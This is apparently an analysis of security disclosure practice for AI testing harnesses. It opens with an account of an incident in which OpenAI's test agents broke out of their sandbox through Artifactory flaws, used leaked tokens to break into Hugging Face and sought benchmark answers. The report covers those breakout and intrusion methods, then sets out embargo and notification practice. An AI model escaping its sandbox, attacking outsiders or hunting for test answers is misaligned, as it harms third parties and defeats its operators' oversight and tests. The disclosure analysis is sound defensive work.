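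The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tasks. They collected login tokens that people had left in public places, then used the tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's service to break in between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's later account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the customer content they accessed consisted of five datasets, all apparently connected to the challenges and solutions of such tests.

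The test itself was part of the cause, because some tasks were so hard that they gave persistent agents a reason to look for another way to get the answers. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations, and the benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed in their notes.

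The table combines the dates in OpenAI's, Hugging Face's and JFrog's own documents.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet by exploiting Artifactory |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovers the administrator access |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw to JFrog |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through the rebuilt server |
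| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion earlier that week, announces it |
| 19 July | An alarm leads OpenAI to stop its ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role, without naming Artifactory |
| 27 July | JFrog announces a fix and publishes 13 CVE identifiers |
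| 28 July | OpenAI names Artifactory |
| 12 August | JFrog publishes 25 more CVE identifiers |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

### Where the time went

Once people at the three companies recognised a problem, they mostly reported it quickly. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw a day after discovering the administrator access. It told Hugging Face on the day it linked its own agents to the intrusion, and told the public a day later. Hugging Face went public three days after the intrusion ended, although it didn't yet know which model was behind the attack. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

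Recognising the problem took much longer. The agents' first administrator access went undiscovered for nine days, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the intrusion into Hugging Face to realise that its own agents were responsible. Disclosure rules can't do much about such delays, because their deadlines normally run from when somebody knows there is something to disclose.

The two companies could have made the connection sooner. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. The Decoder, citing Reuters and a Hugging Face co-founder, reports that the companies didn't communicate until around 20 July. This is compatible with OpenAI's account if the co-founder meant communication about who was responsible. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked for help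 revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. OpenAI says that Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

So Hugging Face had held a clue to the attacker's identity, though the address may have meant nothing to its staff. Organisations that run hacking tests could make such clues easier to use by giving the servers that carry test traffic recognisable names and publishing an emergency contact for them. This takes little effort, and although it wouldn't help identify agents that hide their traffic behind other people's services, as some of OpenAI's did, it would help with those that don't.

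OpenAI's own account is the only source for most of the dates before 16 July. METR (2026) and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behaviour together and took no payment, but their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned remedies. Several of the dates make OpenAI look careless, which is some reason to believe them.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) is more flattering to both companies. It praises OpenAI for reporting the flaws "immediately" and claims that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. "Immediately" is fair for the flaw reported on 6 July, if the delay is measured from when staff discovered it. The claim about patching is hard to accept. If the first event was the July outage, agents were exploiting the supposedly patched system within four days of it. If it was the first exploitation,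 in May, the patch came about six weeks later. On 21 July, OpenAI still said it was working with the vendor on a patch.

### Why the counts of flaws differ

News reports and company statements give several numbers for the flaws in Artifactory, and most of them are correct counts of different things.

- **One:** In an update of 28 July to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) described a single unknown vulnerability that its models had exploited to reach the internet. It added that its models had found others during the later review.
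- **Eight:** The release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 credit eight CVE identifiers to OpenAI staff, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.
- **Nine:** Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* gives this figure for the flaws that OpenAI's models uncovered. It matches the number of flaws that JFrog's advisories list as fixed in 7.161.15, so one of the nine may have had another finder.
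- **Thirteen:** JFrog published 13 identifiers on 27 July. Nine were for the flaws fixed in 7.161.15, and the other four were for flaws fixed in earlier releases.

OpenAI's technical report describes at least four flaws that agents used, which let them contact outside addresses, become administrators, replace a trusted container image with their own, and run code on the Artifactory server. The earlier numbers are not counts of the flaws agents used.

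The flaw that OpenAI reported on 6 July may not be among the eight or the nine. OpenAI's description closely matches CVE-2026-65616, which JFrog lists as fixed in version 7.146.27, part of an older line of the product. The image flaw is missing even from the thirteen. Agents exploited it from 9 July to try to run their own code on a test's target, though OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the substituted image. JFrog published it on 12 August as CVE-2026-66384, with "medium" severity and a fix in 7.161.16. A customer who upgraded to 7.161.15 on the day of JFrog's announcement therefore still had a flaw that agents had already exploited.

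For users, having all the fixes matters more than the total number of flaws, and in this case one upgrade wasn't enough. JFrog published 43 vulnerability identifiers for Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August, after publishing one in the almost two years before that. The August entries don't say who found the flaws, so it isn't clear how many came from OpenAI. A maintainer that has just learned of several serious flaws in a product should expect people to find more, and should tell customers to expect further updates.

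### Who found the flaws

The agents found at least some of these flaws, and OpenAI's staff learned of them afterwards from the damage. JFrog's announcement credits OpenAI's models with the discoveries, while the release notes credit members of OpenAI's staff. Both credits are defensible, because the models found the flaws and people confirmed and reported them.

Who must report a vulnerability matters more than who gets credit for finding it. The agents shared their discoveries with one another for weeks, but this didn't help JFrog. Only the organisation running such agents can report what they find, so it should accept the finder's responsibilities as soon as the evidence is in its logs and its staff have reason to look. For OpenAI, that point arguably came on 27 June, nine days before the report to JFrog. By then, responders had linked the activity to agents that were using Artifactory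 to reach other parts of the network.

That standard is demanding. A large company's tests produce far more text than anyone can read, and an agent's claim to have found a vulnerability is often wrong, so it would be unreasonable to start the clock whenever a transcript mentions a flaw. But an alarm about real activity on the network is much better evidence, and should at least prompt somebody to ask whether another company's product has failed.

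OpenAI was also an unusual finder because its own systems were exploiting the flaws. Ordinary finders can test a flaw on their own machine and then stop. OpenAI reported one flaw and restarted its tests a day later, with agents that still had access to the same product and a strong incentive to find another flaw in it. Reporting a flaw doesn't contain the agent that exploited it, so the operator should also put a separate barrier behind the product before any test resumes. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this environment.

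### What an embargo can protect after a flaw has been used

An embargo normally protects users from attackers who don't yet know about the flaw. It loses its purpose if the attackers already know, so many finders then shorten or end it. Here, the only known attackers were OpenAI's agents, and secrecy could still protect JFrog's other customers from everyone else, though it could do nothing for Hugging Face.

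But the secret was less secure than a typical embargoed report. On 13 July, the agents used an account on an outside storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, to store material for one of the Artifactory attacks. The material was publicly accessible, and OpenAI began removing it only after the alarm of 19 July. There is no evidence that a stranger found it, but a company that asks for an embargo after an incident should first check whether its agents have already published the flaw.

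OpenAI's statement of 21 July was a reasonable compromise. OpenAI disclosed that agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in a package proxy but didn't name the product. An informed reader could have narrowed it down to a handful, so the compromise could work only briefly. JFrog announced its fix six days later, and OpenAI first named Artifactory the next day (Fortune, 2026). On 31 July, the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre (NCSC) issued its own notice, *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), which refers users to both companies' pages.

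A later flaw in Artifactory shows why the order of fix and publication matters. On 28 August, JFrog published CVE-2026-82329, which could let a stranger on the network become an administrator, together with fixed versions and a temporary workaround. Five days later, on 2 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). If JFrog had published the details before it had a fix, customers would have faced the same attackers with fewer ways to protect themselves. This is a good reason to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, but not after that, when users need to know why they should upgrade quickly.

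Users also need to know when someone has already exploited a flaw, because installing a fix is enough only if nobody has attacked them. After an attack, they also have to search for new accounts, altered packages and stolen keys. Some of JFrog's older advisories, such as one for a 2022 flaw, included a line on exploitation, but its entries for the July flaws do not. Customers could learn about the exploitation from JFrog's blog post, but many people who look up a CVE identifier will never see it.

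### Notifying the outsiders

The agents got as far as they did by combining the mistakes of several organisations.

| What the agents used | Kind of fault | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in Artifactory | Vulnerability | JFrog |
| A shared login that could write to Artifactory | Unsafe setup | OpenAI |
| Flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets | Vulnerability in an online service | Hugging Face |
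| Login tokens left in public places | Users' mistakes | The users and the services that issued the tokens |
| An application without a login, hosted at the cloud company Modal | Misconfiguration | The Modal customer who ran it |

An advisory about Artifactory helps with only the first of these. The Modal customer, for instance, may never have heard of Artifactory. They needed to know that strangers had taken over the application and were sending traffic through it. Modal has confirmed that its platform kept customers isolated, so Modal had nothing to patch.

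OpenAI's update of 28 July listed four accounts, each on a different service, that agents had accessed during the Hugging Face incident. The agents had used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the other two. Agents had also accessed a few more accounts in other tests. The update came more than two weeks after the agents had begun to use such accounts, and in it OpenAI promised to keep notifying the services' owners.

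Telling the service is a sensible first step because the service can revoke a token within minutes and usually knows how to reach the account holder. The account holder also needs to know, because only they can judge whether the data behind the account was sensitive. Some services may treat a leaked token as the customer's own fault and do nothing more, so the tester should ask the service to pass on the notice and confirm that it has done so.

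A good notice would include the accounts and addresses involved, the exact period, the credentials the agents obtained, whatever they changed and what the tester still has. For example, OpenAI's agents downloaded a private 731 MB dataset for CyberGym, a related hacking benchmark, into OpenAI's own environment. The dataset's owner would want to know who can read the copy and when OpenAI will delete it. The benchmark's maintainers also need to know about the leak because it could invalidate future scores.

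None of this requires the tester to reveal the vulnerability. Hugging Face could revoke credentials and rebuild machines without knowing how the agents had got through Artifactory. An embargo on a product's flaw therefore doesn't justify waiting to tell the people harmed by the tester's agents.

### Irregular's test environments

Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, supplied some environments that had internet access by mistake. Because this was a misconfiguration, a CVE identifier would not have helped anyone.

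Irregular's customers needed to know first, and then anyone their models had affected. When a supplier's setting is wrong, the first customer to notice a problem may think the fault is its own. The supplier knows who else received the same environment, so it should tell all of them at once, without waiting to learn whether each has had an incident. A customer who finds the fault first should tell the supplier immediately so it can warn the others.

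Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real outside systems. OpenAI, Meta and Google have also made disclosures. To compare them, outsiders need to know when and how each company learned of the fault, when it told the people affected, and how many runs it searched. Even if two companies publish on the same day, they deserve different amounts of credit if one found the fault in its own logs and the other learned of it from its supplier.

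The number of runs checked matters because these cases are so rare. If each of Anthropic's three cases was a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, Anthropic would have had to check almost two-thirds of the runs, and to be sure of including all three, it had to check every run. A company's statement that it "found no incidents" therefore means little unless the company also reports how many runs it checked. Even a complete search can miss a case if the reviewers, who may be other models, don't recognise it.

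### AISI's incident

In AISI's incident, the agents used internet access that AISI had granted on purpose, and their attempts against outsiders failed. The incident involved no vulnerability or wrong setting. AISI published its report in August, a month after the test, and in October it published an account of the changes it had made.

Whether testers should privately notify the targets of failed attacks is debatable. If testers reported every odd request an agent sent to a public website, the recipients would soon ignore the reports. But a target may well notice a failed attack and spend days investigating it as a crime, as Hugging Face did with a successful one. A fair rule would be to notify anyone an agent deliberately attacked, whether or not the attack worked, but not people whose public pages it only visited. Testers should also report the attack to the company that supplied the model,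 because other testers may be running the same model with the same access.

This incident required changes to which tests get internet access, what the agents may do with it and who watches them. No software update could have prevented it, including the October releases of Inspect. A follow-up report is particularly valuable after such an incident because outsiders can't check a version number to see whether the problem is fixed.

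### Contracts that require a search of past runs

One proposal is that testing contracts should require suppliers to identify past runs affected by a fault found later. At present, a supplier could fix a faulty environment for future tests and leave each customer to work out what happened in earlier ones.

There is a good case for the proposal. The supplier knows which versions of an environment had the fault and when it delivered them, so customers could avoid having to search all their past runs. Those runs can also contain incidents that nobody followed up at the time. OpenAI's technical report says that one day in May, agents in an unrelated project used six leaked Hugging Face tokens and set up a relay for their traffic on Hugging Face's service. OpenAI has no evidence that this was linked to the July intrusion, but the tokens' owners had as much reason to want to know about it as anyone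 affected in July.

A supplier can't always tell which runs caused harm, because the customer may run the tests on its own machines and keep the transcripts secret, particularly for an unreleased model. Dividing the duty would be more workable. Within a few days of confirming a fault, the supplier would tell the customer which environments were faulty and on what dates, and the customer would search its transcripts and notify any outsiders affected. A supplier that runs the tests itself would have to do both.

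The duty could also give suppliers a reason not to look for faults, since they would have to pay for an expensive search whenever they found one. Customers could reduce this problem by sharing the cost of the search when the supplier reported the fault itself, and by making the supplier pay in full if it knew about the fault and didn't report it. Small suppliers would still find the duty a burden, and some might raise their prices or leave the market. That is a serious drawback when few companies build these tests, but without the duty, the cost would fall on outsiders who never agreed to the test.

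The search would be possible only if the contract specified which records to keep. For each run, these should include the version of the environment, its network settings, the start and end times, and the outside addresses it contacted. The addresses are especially useful because a run that was supposed to be offline but contacted an outside address is suspicious whatever its transcript contains. These records are small compared with the transcripts, so keeping them for a year or two would take little storage. The parties would have to agree on this before the first test, because nobody can reconstruct the records after a fault is found.

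## From a private report to a fix

Most vulnerability reports are less urgent than a warning to the victims of an incident, because there is no sign that anyone has exploited the defect. The maintainer tries to fix it before an attacker finds it.

### A worked example

Suppose an open-source harness accepts scenario files in a plain settings format, and its maintainers promise in the documentation that loading one never runs code. A researcher downloads a shared file and finds that the harness treats one of the settings as a program and runs it on the host. The three maintainers also have other jobs.

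The dates below are illustrative, though a small project with attentive maintainers could meet them. Disclosure deadlines normally run from the day of the report, so that day is day 0.

| Day | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Minimal proof | Researcher |
| 0 | Private report | Researcher |
| 2 | Acknowledgement | Maintainers |
| 5 | Reproduction | Maintainers |
| 7 | Scope decision | Maintainers |
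| 8–14 | Search for related flaws | Maintainers and researcher |
| 21 | Private patch | Maintainers, with the researcher testing it |
| 25 | Early notice to major users | Maintainers |
| 28 | Release of the fixed version, with an advisory | Maintainers |
| 42 | Publication of the technical details | Researcher |

The proof of concept should show that code runs on the host and do nothing more. Creating an empty file in a temporary folder is enough. The researcher should work on their own machine, with no real API keys on it, and shouldn't upload the exploit file to a public collection to see whether anyone loads it.

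Many open-source harnesses are hosted on GitHub, where an ordinary issue is public as soon as someone posts it. But a project can turn on private vulnerability reporting, which adds a form that goes only to the maintainers. Submitting the form creates a draft security advisory, where the researcher and the maintainers can discuss the flaw, write a patch in a private copy of the code and request a CVE identifier. If the project hasn't turned this on, the researcher should look for a contact address in the project's SECURITY.md file.

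A good report saves the maintainers work. Promptfoo asks for steps to reproduce the problem, the affected version, the impact, and whether an attacker needs local access. It can sort reports faster if they also identify the faulty code and confirm that the latest release has the problem. The researcher should propose a publication date in the first message, because a date first mentioned in week six sounds like a threat. In this example, the researcher proposes publishing by day 60.

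The three maintainers take two days to acknowledge the report, while Promptfoo promises to acknowledge reports within one business day. An acknowledgement only means somebody has read the report. On day 5 the maintainers reproduce the problem on a fresh installation and check which past releases have it, since users will later need to know.

The scope decision is easy because the documentation promised that loading a file runs no code. If the maintainers had decided the behaviour was intended, the researcher could have warned users publicly at once, since there is no reason to keep a feature secret.

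The maintainers then spend a week looking for the same mistake elsewhere and find a second setting with the same problem. Developers often repeat a mistake, as Autolabel's developers did in the code for two kinds of task, and attackers can use a public fix for one instance to work out what to search for.

By day 21 a patch is ready, and the researcher tries to get around it. GitHub doesn't run automated tests in the private copy of the code, so the maintainers run them on their own machines. They keep the patch out of the public code until release day, because anyone who follows the project could read it.

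On day 25 the maintainers tell four organisations that use the harness for sensitive tests to expect a security release in three days. Some tests run for days, so these organisations need time to plan a pause. The notice doesn't have to describe the flaw. Choosing who gets it is awkward, because smaller users are just as exposed, but anyone who learns of the coming release can start looking for the flaw. Three days' notice seems tolerable to me, but three weeks would be too long.

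The researcher waits two weeks after the release before publishing the technical details, which gives people time to finish long tests and upgrade. The delay protects users less than it appears to, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of open-source code and see what changed.

### How the example compares with published deadlines

The best-known deadline comes from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used products. Starting in 2021, its *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to release a fix. If a vendor met that deadline, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details.

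Project Zero replaced this rule in November 2026. It now publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not it has been fixed, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. There are exceptions for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, flaws whose details are already public, and vendors who ask the team to publish. The team may occasionally allow more time for hardware flaws.

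Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic shortened its deadlines for flaws that its own models find. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A maintainer who is making progress may get another 14 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the deadline had been 90 days.

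The table applies these rules to the worked example and to a case with no fix.

| Rule | Technical details if the fix comes on day 28 | Technical details if there is no fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | Day 58 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero now | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero from 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero from 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic from 1 January 2027, serious flaws | About day 58 | Day 30, or day 44 with an extension |

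Project Zero's stricter rule currently keeps the details of a quickly fixed flaw secret for longer than the old rule did, unless the vendor asks for earlier publication. It is much harsher on a vendor that needs 85 days to fix a flaw.

These rules bind only the organisations that adopted them, and others have different policies. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves its timelines open-ended by default, because the company expected its models to find more complex bugs that would take longer to fix well. Promptfoo asks finders to keep the details private until it releases a fix or agrees on a date, and sets no deadline for either. A finder who accepts such terms can do little to press for a fix if the work stalls.

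Fixing a flaw in 28 days is fast but not unusual. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 bugs from 2026 that vendors had fixed by 3 November. They fixed 19 within 30 days and 36 within 60. The developers of FreeType, an open-source library for displaying fonts, never took more than four days, and the Linux kernel's developers took between seven and 31 days. The chip designer Imagination took 84 to 101 days for its graphics software. These figures make vendors look somewhat faster than they are, since they leave out bugs that are still open. Six reports had passed their 90-day deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

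### When the maintainer doesn't answer

If the researcher has heard nothing by day 7, the message may be in a spam filter, or the one person who reads that address may be on holiday. The researcher can contact another maintainer or the university or company behind the project, or open a public issue that asks for a security contact without mentioning the flaw.

Organisations that report many vulnerabilities have written rules for when a vendor doesn't respond. The security research firm modzero may publish 14 days after its first notification if a vendor ignores repeated attempts to reach it. According to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022), the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, could publish 15 business days after its first attempt to reach an unresponsive vendor. Anthropic aims to bring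 in an outside coordinator after 15 days and to publish only when the original deadline expires.

Anthropic's approach suits harnesses best because many have only one or two maintainers, and publishing after two weeks would expose every user if a maintainer was away. A finder who suspects that attackers already know about the flaw has a good reason to move faster.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can help because it has contacts that a lone researcher lacks, and maintainers are less likely to mistake its emails for a scam. It accepts anonymous reports and can find out whose software has the same flaw, but it can't make a volunteer write a patch. CERT/CC has long aimed to publish about 45 days after a report, so a researcher who involves it should ask early which deadline will apply.

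If nobody fixes the flaw, the finder can still tell users how to protect themselves. For the invented harness, the advice would be to load other people's scenario files only on a disposable machine with no valuable keys. The finder can leave out working attack code, since users don't need it to follow that advice. Someone who wants to take over an abandoned project will need the details, but can ask for them privately.

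### One flaw in several products

Now suppose the harness shares a different flaw with two of its sandbox plug-ins and with the container runtime, the program that starts the containers. Four groups of maintainers have to release their fixes on the same day, because an attacker can study the first fix and use it to attack the programs that are still unpatched. The slowest group therefore sets the date, and the others have to hold their finished patches. If one group works at FreeType's speed and another at Imagination's, the faster group could wait three months.

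Users may still be at risk after the runtime's developers release their fix. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the time between a supplier's fix and its arrival in dependent products the "upstream patch gap". For instance, a harness that ships with its own copy of the runtime stays vulnerable until its maintainers replace that copy.

To shorten the gap, Project Zero began in July 2025 to announce each report within about a week. The announcement names the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Willis argues that this doesn't help attackers. That is fair for an operating system, but I doubt it holds for a small harness in late 2026. Someone who learns that such a harness has an unfixed flaw can have an AI model read all its code in an afternoon.

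Every additional party also makes a leak more likely. If each party independently has a 2% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of a leak is about 6% with three parties and 33% with 20. The 2% is invented, but the risk grows in this way whatever the true figure is. A longer embargo raises each party's chance of leaking.

Linux distributors receive advance warning of vulnerabilities through private mailing lists, and they reduce the risk of leaks by keeping embargoes short. The maximum is 14 days, according to Dahlman (2026) in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to a public security list. Dahlman also considers a newer kind of leak, in which a researcher discusses a secret flaw with a chatbot whose provider trains new models on conversations. He thinks 14 days is too short for this to matter because training a model takes longer, but this argument is weaker for a 90-day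 embargo.

CERT/CC's Allen Householder designed Vultron, a protocol for handling cases with many parties, and published it in 2022. Longpre and colleagues describe it as a formal model based on states. It tracks three things separately:

- **Each party's progress with the report**, from receiving it, through judging whether it is valid, to accepting, deferring or closing it.
- **The embargo**, which the parties share, and which may be proposed, active, under revision or over.
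- **The state of the flaw itself**, including whether there is a fix, whether users have installed it, whether the public knows, and whether attackers have begun to exploit it.

Keeping these separate prevents a common confusion. The harness's maintainers may have finished their patch while a plug-in's maintainer is still deciding whether the report is valid, yet both are under the same embargo. If the flaw becomes public or attacks begin, the embargo ends for everybody, however far each party has got. Vultron lists what the parties have to agree on, though it can't make them agree on a date.

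In the four-party case, the finder should first contact the runtime's developers, since the other fixes depend on theirs. One person or coordinator should keep a list of everyone who knows about the flaw. All parties should agree in advance to publish whatever fixes and workarounds they have if the flaw leaks. Sometimes a stricter default setting in the harness can lower the risk before the runtime is fixed, without revealing the flaw.

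### FLARE-AI

Someone who finds a problem in several companies' AI models may have to report it to each company separately, on forms that ask for different things. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, published in June 2026, so that a person can write one report and send it to everyone concerned.

FLARE-AI is an open-source web form. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form directs the person to the proper authorities and blocks the normal report. The other two answers determine which questions come next. The form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. The optional ones include how to reproduce the problem, whom it affects and when the reporter plans to publish. The existing forms in the researchers' survey had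 between seven and 53 fields.

The reporter can download the finished report and handle it privately, because FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy by default. Otherwise, the reporter selects recipients from dozens of AI developers, coordinators, government agencies and incident databases, and FLARE-AI sends the report by email or directly to their systems. It suggests recipients based on the report's contents, such as the developer of a model the report names, and also CERT/CC if the report is about a security vulnerability.

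Longpre and colleagues showed early versions of FLARE-AI to their 49 experts between June and August 2025. Security researchers used the prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier, and said where they got stuck. In response, Longpre and colleagues added an "unknown" option, for instance, for people who couldn't tell which model they had been using. People who file reports mostly wanted a shorter form, while those who receive them wanted more detail. The consultation probably improved the form, but it doesn't show whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes, which the paper leaves to future research.

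FLARE-AI is a poor fit for the invented harness flaw. Many of its questions concern the model, how the reporter accessed it, the company policies it may have violated and the harm to individuals and society. The harness flaw would exist whichever model was under test, so naming a model would send the report to a company that can't fix the flaw. Sending the report to many recipients would also add parties to the embargo. FLARE-AI can pass on a request for secrecy and is designed to give incident databases only public information, but it is still safest to tell only those who need to know.

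A separate system for AI flaws makes sense because a model's flaws can be harder to confirm than a software bug. The invented harness either runs the hidden code or doesn't, and users can tell from the version number whether they have the fix. A model, however, may misbehave in three conversations out of a hundred, and its developer may change it without any visible sign, after which nobody outside can reproduce the problem. Longpre and colleagues point out that ordinary disclosure has little precedent for such cases.

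So the researcher should use GitHub's private form for the harness and keep FLARE-AI for problems in the models themselves. But if a scoring flaw in the harness distorted the safety results of several companies' models, FLARE-AI could be a quick way to tell those companies once the harness's maintainers have confirmed it.

### Reports that AI systems find and write

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and fixed 629, about one in eight of those reported. That share should rise, since the most recent reports were only days old, but the backlog is still large. Two of the published flaws affect software that isolates tests, namely runc, which starts containers, and Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines.

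In April, Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, wrote in the discussion Dahlman had joined that his projects' processes were "bursting at the seams". Private reports are particularly burdensome because only a few trusted people may work on them, while anyone can help with a public bug.

Reports of real bugs also add to maintainers' burden. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the findings from Anthropic's models and confirmed 94.2% as real. But this figure includes bugs that maintainers may decline to fix, for example because they never promised that their project would withstand that kind of attack. Maintainers received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without the outside firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for raw findings.

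Anthropic's disclosure policy tries to limit the burden on maintainers. Anthropic labels flaws that were found by AI, includes a candidate patch where it can, and, before sending a project many reports, asks the maintainers what pace they can sustain. Other finders should copy these rules, especially the last one, because a maintainer with 40 valid reports and one free evening a week has no good way to choose among them.

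Maintainers can also publish a list of what they don't treat as a vulnerability, as curl does with its sixteen exclusions. Both people and AI tools can use such a list. When AI-assisted scanners examined curl's code in 2026, they read the project's policy and used it to label a whole class of findings as real bugs but not security issues, before a human had to look at them. The list works partly because each entry gives a reason, so readers can apply it to cases the maintainers didn't foresee.

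An entry for a harness might exclude code in a scorer, because the user chose the scorer, but still count code that runs from a cell in a dataset. Another useful entry would cover mismatches between the documentation and the code, which AI scanners report constantly. These matter for security only if the code lacks a protection described in the documentation, such as a container without network access.

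Exclusion lists don't stop people who paste a model's output into a report without reading the output or the list. A badly worded entry, such as Promptfoo's exclusion for untrusted models, can also hide a real flaw. A person who is unsure whether the entry applies can report the problem anyway, but a scanner that applies it too literally might drop the finding without anyone knowing.

AI tools also make it more likely that two finders will claim the same flaw, which gives each of them a reason to publish first. To address this, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the text but lets others check it later. Any finder can easily do the same to claim credit without breaking an embargo. The hash proves only that the finding existed when the hash was published, and Anthropic notes that the dates in its list come from its own records and can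 be earlier than the hash's publication.

### Whether embargoes should be shorter

A long embargo makes sense if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime and attackers need time to turn a published fix into an attack. AI has weakened both assumptions, and the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that they no longer hold. Project Zero now plans as if attackers could exploit a flaw the moment a fix appears, though it calls this an imperfect model. The team also finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers can presumably do something similar.

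It is less clear how often two parties find the same flaw. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic says there are more of these cases than before but gives no figure. The two separate reports of the MCP Inspector flaw are suggestive but are only one case.

However, a deadline helps only if the maintainer can meet it. In the same ITPro article, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that overloaded maintainers will "burn out and give up". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, vendors gave Project Zero a similar warning. They also feared that a sudden cut to the deadline would expose unfixed bugs, and that they would have to fix bugs reported by Project Zero before more serious ones reported by others. Project Zero responded by phasing in the shorter deadline, which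 makes the change less sudden but doesn't address the concern about which bugs vendors must fix first.

There is some evidence that firm deadlines speed up fixes. Google Project Zero (2019) found that one vendor's response had become 40% faster over seven years, and that another had doubled the regularity of its security updates because of the policy. The team had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, so vendors knew the deadline was serious. A large vendor can respond to this pressure by hiring people, but three volunteers can't, and they may stop maintaining their tool instead.

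Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether serious flaws should have shorter deadlines. Project Zero argues that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. That seems right, but severity does affect how much users lose if attackers find it, and different deadlines help an overloaded maintainer decide what to fix first. For a small project, Anthropic's approach of setting shorter deadlines for serious flaws is more useful, as long as the finder and the maintainer don't spend the first week arguing over the severity rating.

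Stanley was tempted to go much further. In a passage quoted by Tarreau (2026) in the same discussion, he considers assuming that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and ending embargoes for all such flaws. This would let far more people help with the fixes, but it would also reveal the flaws to attackers who hadn't been looking for them. The assumption is also surely false for some flaws that are harder to find.

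Keeping a flaw secret protects a harness less than it protects most software, because people routinely run capable models inside a harness. Some of those models are told to find vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's agents found flaws in Artifactory that its maker didn't know about. During a 90-day embargo, models may therefore have thousands of chances to find a harness flaw before anyone warns the operators.

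For a harness with active maintainers, I would set a deadline of 30 to 45 days, with one extension if they are clearly making progress. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder should publish the affected versions and a workaround but hold back the technical details for another few weeks. Operators could then stop loading strangers' files, or move their tests to a machine with nothing worth stealing, while the maintainers finish the patch.

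## What a security advisory should say

Most users learn about a vulnerability from its security advisory, usually on the day the fix comes out. They have to use the advisory to work out whether the flaw affects them, how quickly to act and, if the product is a harness, whether they can still trust their earlier results.

In 2026, ai-scanner, a tool for testing the safety of AI models, needed a security advisory. 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, makes the web application, which tries a library of known attacks on a model and reports how often they succeed. The flaw, CVE-2026-41512, allowed remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run code on the scanner's server over a network. The scanner builds on garak, NVIDIA's open-source testing tool, which doesn't have the flaw.

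### Two descriptions of the same flaw

The short description in the CVE Program's *Remote code execution via JavaScript injection in `BrowserAutomation::PlaywrightService`* (2026) names the product, the type of flaw and the faulty component. It lists the affected versions, from 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.4.1, and adds that 1.4.1 contains the fix.

GitHub's advisory gives more detail, according to Security Point Break's *Critical AI Red-Team Scanner Flaw Revives an Old Security Lesson* (2026). Any logged-in user could run commands with the application's permissions and steal database passwords, encryption keys and API keys. On an installation shared by several organisations, one user might also reach another's data.

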